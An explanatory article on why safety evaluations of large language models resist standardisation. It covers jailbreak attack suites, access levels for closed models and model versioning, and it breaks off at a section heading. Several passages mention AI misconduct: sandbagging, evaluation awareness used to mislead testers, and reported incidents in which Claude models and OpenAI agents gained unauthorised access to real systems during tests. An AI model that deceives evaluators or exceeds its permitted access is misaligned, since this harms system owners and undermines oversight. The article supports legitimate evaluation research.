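# Why safety evaluations of large language models are hard to standardise: compute costs, closed models and changing targets

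## What a repeatable safety evaluation needs, and why some limits may be unavoidable

A safety evaluation of a large language model tests whether the model gives harmful answers or takes harmful actions, including when somebody deliberately tries to make it do so. Developers run these tests before a release, governments run them through specialised institutes, and academic researchers run them to learn which attacks and defences work. The field has no agreed way of running them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published best practices for automated evaluations in July, but excluded deliberate attacks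 on a system's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving harmful help.

The system under test usually includes more than the model. It also includes the standing instructions that come before every conversation, settings such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and any filters on inputs or outputs. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model (the learned numbers that make up the model), so the evaluator assembles the system and can keep a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders send inputs and read outputs through an API, the paid interface to the provider's computers. Some providers also offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they promise to leave unchanged under one name.

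### Three stages of a test

*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety evaluation into three stages: choosing the requests, attacking the model with them, and generating and scoring its answers.

The requests usually come from a published collection, commonly of 100 to 500 prompts that a model should refuse. Researchers often use only some of these prompts, 40 or 50 in some papers, and do not always document which ones. A careful evaluation adds harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

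Models often refuse plainly worded harmful requests, so the evaluator applies a method that changes the input until the model complies. An input that gets past the safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak, and a collection of methods run on the same requests is called an attack suite. Each method has an attack budget, which limits the queries, computation or money it can use on one request. Beyer and colleagues complain that most papers report a method only at the budget that made it look strongest.

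Then the system produces an answer, or many answers, and a judge decides whether they are harmful. The judge is usually another model or a trained classifier, since human readers cost too much, and its errors can differ from one tested model to the next. The share of requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful is the attack success rate, which is the number that ends up in the abstract. (Some authors count the share of attempts instead, which is a different quantity.)

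Most studies make answers easy to repeat by having the model always pick its likeliest next word, but chat services normally sample their words instead. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that a model that looks safe under the repeatable setting may still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time when it samples. The most repeatable setting therefore gives a somewhat inaccurate picture of how the deployed product behaves.

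Small choices within these stages can change the result considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 100 requests each time. They varied only details that a competent researcher might settle either way, such as the version of the conversation format or the numerical precision of the weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that the developer recommends, lowered it to 47 per cent. Part of the 14-point spread could be chance, since a rate near 78 per cent measured on 100 requests has a standard error of about four points. Apart from chance, the variation came from choices that researchers can write down, because the model was open and nobody updated it between runs.

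### Repeating a result and comparing results

Researchers use "reproducible" to mean several things, and *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes the terminology as confusing and often inconsistent. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish repeating a result from comparing results. Repeating a result means testing the same system by the same procedure and getting the same number, within sampling error. Comparing results means using one procedure to test different systems, or different attacks on one system, and drawing conclusions from the difference.

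To repeat a result, an evaluator needs the identical system, including its filters and settings, and the original requests, attack code, budget and judge. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the judge is often a closed model that its provider may change, so a repetition can fail even if the tested model has not changed.

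A researcher who runs one procedure on two closed models in the same week can rank them for that week, even if neither model is available a year later. But the two numbers have to measure the same thing, which is hard to ensure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that are together sufficient: the underlying quantities must be comparable, and each attack success rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To define each quantity, they ask evaluators to write out what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the requests represent, and under what conditions (access, resources, information) the attacker works. The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts at each request are combined into one verdict.

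That last choice sounds like bookkeeping. In their worked example it decides the result. Huang and colleagues had reported 89 per cent success for their own new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 per cent for an established one. For the established attack they scored one answer per request. For the new one they generated 392 answers per request and scored the most promising. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

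1 − (1 − p)^K.

A request that works once in a hundred tries has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A larger sample would not reconcile these two figures, because the first is the success rate per try and the second is the chance of any success across all the tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more varied. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Chu and colleagues had earlier reported 31 per cent for a single unaltered attempt on the same model, and 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack methods. The two studies used different judges, so the 83 and 88 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a fair amount of the attack's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts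 rather than a clever method.

Another laboratory might reproduce both of Huang and colleagues' figures perfectly, but that would not improve the comparison between them. Schwinn and colleagues observe a related problem, also common, in which a paper's published code may reproduce its own result, but differences in software and settings between two papers make it unclear whether the newer method is an improvement.

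### Why image classifiers were easier to standardise

Earlier research on attacks against machine learning studied a much more clearly defined problem. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, and an attack alters the picture slightly to make the label wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a standard test from this. For a picture x with true label y, an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ such that the classifier's label for x + δ is not y, while no colour value in the picture changes by more than a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing that share exactly is generally intractable, so the benchmark runs a fixed set of four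 attacks and reports the share of pictures that are still labelled correctly under all of them, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Rules this strict make results repeatable. Croce and colleagues put more than 80 models up for download, so anybody could run the same attacks on the same weights. When they reran the test with four random seeds on four of the models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points. One run took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on a single graphics processor, whereas some attacks on language models need hundreds of thousands of queries for one request. Different versions of the supporting software changed plain accuracy on one dataset by up to 0.16 points, so Croce and colleagues kept the versions fixed. The corresponding effect in the Llama experiment was 14 points, nearly a hundred times larger, though the comparison is loose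 because that figure is for attack success rather than plain accuracy.

Some of this tidiness comes from excluding certain models. Croce and colleagues leave out classifiers with any randomness in them, along with two other types that make standard attacks fail without, in most cases, being much more robust. They chose to cover fewer models so that the test would be reliable. Excluding randomness would also rule out most closed language models because, according to Schwinn and colleagues, users usually cannot force them to answer deterministically.

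The limit ε on pixel changes has no counterpart in language. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why. The right label for an image depends on the image, so if someone replaces a cat with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. Researchers therefore needed a rule that kept the picture essentially the same, and they capped the pixel changes. A harmful answer from a language model is unwanted whatever the input was, so any text that obtains it seems to count as an attack, and there is no natural limit on the text's length or content. One exception is a prompt that supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no interesting weakness.

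Attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can calculate in which direction to adjust each pixel of an image, but text changes in discrete steps, and Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find stronger attacks than automated search does. This difficulty also removes a useful check on the evaluation itself. An attacker with no limits can always beat an image classifier by replacing the picture, so if such an attack fails, the evaluation contains a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check does not work for language models, because even unconstrained attacks do not break them without considerable manual effort.

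Beyer and colleagues find no consensus on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model. In practice, researchers measure it relatively, ranking models by how often an existing attack suite breaks them or by how many iterations the attacks need. A different suite may produce a different ranking.

A standard, repeatable test that needs little compute can still be a poor guide to practice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that the standard image attacks, at a perturbation size of 8/255, alter pictures so strongly that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on very small images do not generalise well to larger ones. Robustness to small image changes also remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and later attacks broke more than 50 defences that leading venues had published.

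### The case that some limits cannot be helped

The argument that some limits are unavoidable rests on four claims. Language is ambiguous, so people will never fully agree on which answers are harmful. Attacks on large models take a lot of computation, so tests stay small. The strongest models are closed, so outsiders cannot keep copies of them, inspect them or stop them from changing. The models also change before a careful study is finished.

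Beyer and colleagues argue that evaluations should be much stricter, but they also discuss objections to this position. They grant that small datasets keep research affordable, that the desire for consistent and objective metrics "may simply be misplaced" for language, and that machine learning has advanced before despite noisy metrics. They also raise the possibility that more capable models will adapt their answers to mislead researchers. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, can do this selectively, and better scoring would not prevent it.

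Rando and colleagues write that the providers of many influential models update them silently, so evaluators cannot be sure which version they tested. Schwinn and colleagues add that when a published attack stops working on a closed model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved or the provider added a filter. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls these difficulties the versioning problem, and notes that providers host such models as commercial products and often withdraw old ones. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) gives an example from a coding benchmark rather than a safety test. Repeating two parts of an earlier study took more than 3,000 API requests, and during the work the provider deprecated one of the tested models, a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers finished their runs in time, but others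 may not be able to check them later.

A limit on standardising safety evaluations may come from the task itself, from current prices, or from an organisation's decision. Only limits of the first kind are strictly unavoidable, because they would remain even if computation and labour were free and every developer, researcher and journal cooperated. Limits that would disappear if the work were cheap enough are real for a university group this year, but they could change as prices do. Limits that would disappear if a particular organisation acted differently result from its decisions, however fixed they look from outside.

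Providers decide when to retire their models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* lists what they could do to help researchers: let users specify the exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give assurances that they will do both. Providers can still have good reasons to change a model. A company that fixes a vulnerability the day after someone publishes an attack is protecting its users, but it also prevents researchers from repeating the experiment on the same system.

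Ambiguity about what counts as harmful is the limit most likely to be strictly unavoidable, but how much it matters depends on the research question. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that most, if not all, developers regard as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues go further and suggest very narrow targets, such as whether an attack can get a model to use slurs, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. This makes the measurement cleaner but less relevant, and they concede that simplified problems may widen the gap between research and real threats. Researchers comparing how efficiently two attack methods search can avoid most of the limits above by using an old open-weight model and a simple target, but those results won't show what a determined person could get out of this month's most capable service.

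## Getting access to a closed model

An outside researcher with an account can send a closed model any request and read the reply. Researchers call this black-box access. It is enough to show that a customer can get harmful help by asking in a particular way, or that a published attack no longer works. Many other tests need information the API does not return.

### What the API leaves out

The largest omission from API access is the inside of the model. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the answer. An attacker can use gradients to estimate which changes to try, but with only an API has to search by trial and error. Open weights also let the evaluator record activations, the values that the model calculates between reading a request and writing a reply.

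Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators without access to a model's activations cannot run probes for internal signs of dishonesty, or alter the activations to bring out behaviour that no prompt has uncovered. According to the research that Charnock and colleagues review, these methods can find dangerous capabilities that input-output testing misses. Input-output testing was also unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a specific trigger sets off). So although a successful attack through an API is good evidence of a weakness, evaluators can infer rather little about safety from a failed one.

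Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data, can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts don't, so it gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model could help with. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed six developers and found that many APIs allowed some fine-tuning. But the test needs unfiltered data, so a provider that screens training data for harmful content prevents it.

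Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide this text or show only a summary. An evaluator who can't read it has trouble telling whether a poor answer reflects a lack of ability, a refusal, or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Some providers also withhold token probabilities. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and an evaluator who sees these numbers can read off the chance of a "yes" at a given point from one query. Without them, the evaluator has to sample the answer over and over. Estimating a probability p with a standard error s takes about

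p(1 − p) / s²

samples, so estimating a probability of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.3 points takes 1,100 queries instead of one. The saving is smaller for long answers, where harm depends on many tokens and a judge has to read the whole text. Control over sampling settings matters too, since a study that needs every model to choose its words in the same way can't include one whose provider fixes those settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all offered some control over sampling in the past, as Charnock and colleagues note.

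A closed model's API returns only the output of the whole system, so a refusal by the model can look the same as a block by a filter. An outsider can measure how well the combination works, which is what matters to customers, but can't measure how much harmful help the model would give if somebody got past the filter. Nor can the outsider compare the refusal training of two models if one of them sits behind a better filter. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that researchers often had no access to filters as separate components, or to base models, which have not had safety training.

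### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies describe access inconsistently, so "external testing" in a release document may mean anything from a few days of queries to a long investigation. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

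| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse; full reasoning; filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; the filters' own responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
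| Information | Standing instructions; risky topics in the training data; how the filters work and perform; statements about internal tests | Settings used in deployment; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that is. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the Code, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as an experimental arrangement, but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They also describe AL1 evaluators as lacking the time to rerun or redesign tests, which is not quite consistent with setting the same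 minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2.

Ordinary API customers have less access than AL1, the lowest level on this scale, because they can't test a model before release, switch off its filters or query a helpful-only version. Most academic studies of closed models have the same limits.

More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues note that some backdoors are very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator with the complete training data. Access to token probabilities can partly offset a short testing window because the evaluator needs fewer samples, but an evaluator given more tools usually needs more time to use them.

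### What companies have given their testers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers with the EU Code in November 2025, relying partly on the companies' survey answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave at least some outside testers early checkpoints, the final release candidates, a version without filters and a helpful-only version. This covers much of the model access in AL1. The longest continuous access any tester had was two to three weeks (at most 15 business days), which falls short of AL1. These were the best terms any tester received, so others may have had less.

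According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind reported giving evaluators between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the filters off but without a helpful-only version. xAI reported giving them more than five weeks with a helpful-only version of its model. Two months later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they thought no leading company had given evaluators more than 20 business days, which xAI's answer would contradict. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check its answer. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

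Companies have gone further than AL1 on some points. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, with details of how the filters work and the scores they assign. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning.

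Evaluations carried out with different levels of access are hard to compare. An evaluator who tested one model for five weeks without filters and another for four days with filters should expect to find more failures in the first, even if the two are equally safe. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges that such evaluations have no technical standards and that evaluators structure their work inconsistently, which makes comparison difficult. It also notes that few organisations can do this work well, a shortage that better access alone would not fix.

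### Testing windows and rate limits

In July 2026, some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single API endpoint with other testers and quickly reached its rate limit.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 10 attack methods on 400 harmful requests, with 25 attempts per request. At an illustrative limit of 50 queries a minute, those 100,000 queries take about 33 hours without interruption. If four teams share the endpoint equally, each team's run takes about five and a half days. A team with a week of access could finish once, but would not have time to repeat the run if it found a mistake in its settings.

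If each attempt is a ten-turn conversation, the same suite needs a million queries, or nearly 14 days of exclusive use of the endpoint. With an attack that needs 200,000 queries per request, testing 100 requests would take about nine months. Evaluators with only brief access therefore tend to run existing tests with basic prompting, which Charnock and colleagues expect to find only obvious vulnerabilities.

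A provider can raise a rate limit, but it must then supply the extra computation. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it gave testers higher quotas than it gave customers, with caps that depended on the test, and the Chinese developer Z.ai said it set no limit for external evaluators. Longer testing windows are harder to grant because they can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the 20 days, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one released.

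Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short access windows and limited APIs are "downstream" of companies letting evaluators in voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result or complains about the terms risks losing access to the next model. Standardising evaluations requires someone to insist on the same conditions at every company, and evaluators who depend on voluntary access are in a weak position to do so.

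### Accounts, terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers without an invitation use an ordinary account and accept the provider's terms of service. To the provider, a safety evaluation looks much like misuse, because one account sends thousands of requests for dangerous help, with many rewordings of each. Harrington and Vermeulen found in August 2024 that developers enforcing their terms could suspend or close accounts that researchers used for evaluation, and that few developers had a sufficient appeals process. A suspension in the middle of a study leaves results for only some attacks. If the more aggressive attacks are more likely to trigger it, the missing results are the ones that would have raised the success rate.

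A safe harbour is a promise by the provider not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Some developers included such promises in their vulnerability-reporting programmes, but Harrington and Vermeulen judged that these might not be enough to stop legal risk from discouraging research. They recommended broader safe harbours and a fast-track appeal for researchers.

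Some developers have also offered researchers subsidised API access, but they choose who gets it. Harrington and Vermeulen worried that developers could favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They proposed that an independent body run access programmes instead. This would also make evaluations easier to repeat, because a second team could apply for the same access without asking the company whose model failed the first team's test.

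### What each side wants to keep private

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients may let somebody reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator ends up with a list of ways past the filters, which would help attackers if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry trade secrets from one to another. Somebody at the company also has to supervise all this, often while preparing a release.

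The tests themselves can also do damage. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, after three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The pause, which had little to do with trade secrets, left outside evaluators without access for weeks until Anthropic resumed the tests with new controls.

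Charnock and colleagues argue that ordinary precautions can probably deal with most of the security risks. An evaluator can work on a model's internals through a special API while the weights stay on the company's servers, or can work on site under a non-disclosure agreement, with an account that expires. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today. However, they rely largely on evidence from audits in other industries, and when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access (full access to the internals) on a closed model. For AL3, the evidence is too limited to support a claim much stronger than "probably".

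Evaluators also have reason to keep their test requests secret, because a developer that can read them can train its next model on them or block those particular wordings. The model will then score better without being much safer. The EU Code therefore forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' permission. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic reported that external evaluators use settings under which it keeps no data, and OpenAI offered this on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither logged nor kept the exchanges.

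The two sides' wishes sometimes conflict. A company that doesn't log an evaluator's queries will find it harder to notice misuse of the helpful-only model. Proposals for mutual privacy try to resolve this with cryptography and special hardware. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into. In principle, the company could put its model inside, the evaluator could add the test requests, and only the score would come out. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the score came from a particular model without revealing its weights. Charnock and colleagues report that these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, privacy on both sides depends mostly on contracts and trust.

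### Closed access as a decision

Companies choose whether to keep their models closed, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them promised to give outsiders access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Both pledges came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July.

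Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubted that six people could do much more than keep up with the documents.

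OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and training records, and can query mid-training versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, Apollo gets more time than AL3 requires and some of the required information, but apparently no access to the model's internals.

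Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, does get access to the internals and will analyse models during training. That would bring outsiders close to the white-box access that nobody had tried in January. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings.

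Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually specific terms. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and can read the models' full reasoning, but Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI pays for the computation but not for the assessment. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

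Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to a CNBC story reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

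The pledges nonetheless support the view that much of the restriction is a choice. Within weeks of deciding to, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a few outsiders access that ordinary customers don't have, without waiting for secure enclaves to improve. They could have offered the full reasoning, the helpful-only versions and the longer windows earlier.

It is less clear that embedding makes evaluations easier to repeat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access, which also makes their findings hard to compare. When METR published a study in November of how fast Anthropic was developing its models, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended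 the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may well be right, but readers still have to take METR's word for the missing evidence.

Part of the remedy is to publish the conditions of access along with the results, so that readers can at least see why two assessments might differ. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of external evaluations, and will list which of its requests OpenAI declined. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

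Companies can end voluntary arrangements whenever they like, so the law matters too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and assess their risks, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds independent evaluators, at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and access that may include activations and gradients. It has exceptions, for instance if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if a company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Code also leaves the choice of evaluator largely to the company and gives university groups no right to repeat a published test.

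### Testing an open-weight model instead

A researcher who can't get enough access to a closed model can test an open-weight one, which removes nearly every obstacle above. No provider can suspend the account, read the test requests or change the model unannounced, and the researcher can use gradients, activations and unfiltered fine-tuning. An open model may be the better choice for comparing attack methods, even for a researcher who could get access to a closed one.

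Evaluators can also use open models to measure how much a black-box test misses. They can test an open model first using only its inputs and outputs, then with full access, and count the failures that only the second test found. If there are many, that is a reason to distrust black-box tests that find no failures in closed models. The proportion missed may be different for a closed model, because it was trained differently.

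Testing an open model can't establish the closed system's own success rate. An attack that works on an open model shows that the weakness is possible, and the researcher can then try it through the closed model's API. But the closed model may have had better refusal training, and its filters may catch the attack. Tests on an open model can also underestimate the risk, because a more capable closed model may follow a complicated attack that a weaker open one can't follow, or give a more useful answer once it complies. An open model from the same developer is probably a closer match, but it lacks the filters on the developer's closed product.

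Open weights also don't reduce the resources that demanding tests require. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated the worst case by fine-tuning the model adversarially. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that this took so many resources that the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments. Anyone can now download gpt-oss, but a team repeating those tests would still need comparable resources.

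## Keeping the tested system the same throughout a study

A researcher who has access to a model also needs it to stay the same until the study ends. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 62,808 answers from six language models but had to exclude 2,000 because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Those 2,000 were all of Gemini's answers on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, included them and reported that the models, when asked directly, gave non-sycophantic answers 29.2 per cent of the time. The revised paper gives 33.8 per cent. The wrong model seems to explain nearly all of the difference, since the post's figures for the other five models average 33.9 per cent.

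### What can change under one name

The most obvious change is to the weights. A provider may train a model further to improve it or to block a newly published jailbreak. It may also quantise the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and money but slightly alters the model's output probabilities.

A provider can also change a system without changing the model's weights, by adding a filter or editing the model's hidden instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third.

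A provider can also route some requests to a different model, perhaps a lighter one at busy times. Using a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers, adds another point where this can happen. Gringras accessed Gemini through three services.

Default settings vary too, usually without documentation. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one developer's own service penalises its model for repeating words within an answer. A researcher who downloaded the same model and ran it without this penalty would get noticeably different text.

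A dated snapshot protects against some of this because its weights should not change during a study. But the provider's promise to keep the model fixed doesn't necessarily cover filters, added instructions, default settings, or the software and hardware that run the model. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users also have no practical way to verify that promise.

Model names without a date may give even less assurance that the tested model will stay the same. Gringras's code requested Mistral Large 2 under the name "mistral-large-latest", and a provider can point such a name at a newer model without any change to the researcher's code.

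### Why identical requests get different answers

Even if the provider changes nothing, a repeated request may get a different answer. One reason is sampling. Setting the "temperature" to zero switches sampling off, but answers often still vary because the model's probabilities fluctuate.

Chauvin and colleagues, drawing on work by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, explain that a provider's computers process many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. Batch size affects the order in which the processor adds long lists of numbers, and because it rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different total. Successive requests may also go to different types of processor. These differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one comes out as more likely. The model then continues from a different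 token, and the rest of the answer may be quite different.

When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, the probabilities of the possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 ordinary requests to several services hosting two open-weight models, with sampling off, and ran the same requests on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. The services probably used different software from the researchers, so this result doesn't show how often a single service gives different outputs for the same request.

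Judge models can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In one of Gringras's checks, the judge model gave the same verdict as before on 10,683 of 10,870 answers (98.3 per cent).

This kind of variation can be avoided, though with drawbacks. Some software gives the same result whatever the batch size, and Mei and colleagues get bit-for-bit identical scores on their own hardware by processing one answer at a time. API customers can't ask for this, and some can't even turn off sampling. Gringras, for example, could not set the temperature for GPT-5.2. A changed answer is therefore not evidence that the system has changed. Researchers have to compare many answers from each period, which raises the statistical questions in the next section.

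### How much the settings matter

In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiment described earlier, Beyer and colleagues used a reference setup with Meta's recommended conversation format, the recommended system message, 16-bit weights, and a strict rule about which characters the attack could use. Each of the other setups changed one thing from this reference.

| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate | Difference |
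|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | |
| Conversation format from the Hugging Face library | 85% | +8 points |
| Weights at 8-bit precision | 71% | −6 points |
| Character rule from a common attack program | 78% | +1 point |
| Looser character rule | 73% | −4 points |
| No system message | 47% | −30 points |

The 8-bit model's success rate was six points lower when only precision differed. Beyer and colleagues write that it was "14% lower", but they compare 71 per cent with 85 per cent, from two setups that also differ in conversation format. With 100 requests per setup, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about six points, so the effect of precision could well be chance. (Using the same requests each time probably makes the real uncertainty somewhat smaller.) The eight-point difference from the conversation format is not conclusive either. Chance can't plausibly explain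 the 30-point difference from the system message, so a researcher who forgot to include that message would report a much safer model.

API customers can write a system message, but unlike people who run Llama locally, they may not be able to see whether the provider adds its own instructions, what numerical precision it runs the model at, or how it formats the conversation.

Teams can also get different results because of settings under their own control. According to Gringras's post, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model in late 2024, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. GSM8K is a capability benchmark of school mathematics problems whose correct answers are not in dispute. The institutes traced the discrepancy to how they extracted answers and to limits on answer length. Gringras also had trouble with length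 limits. Of the 625 responses that came back empty, 519 had reached the limit.

### One model in four deployment configurations

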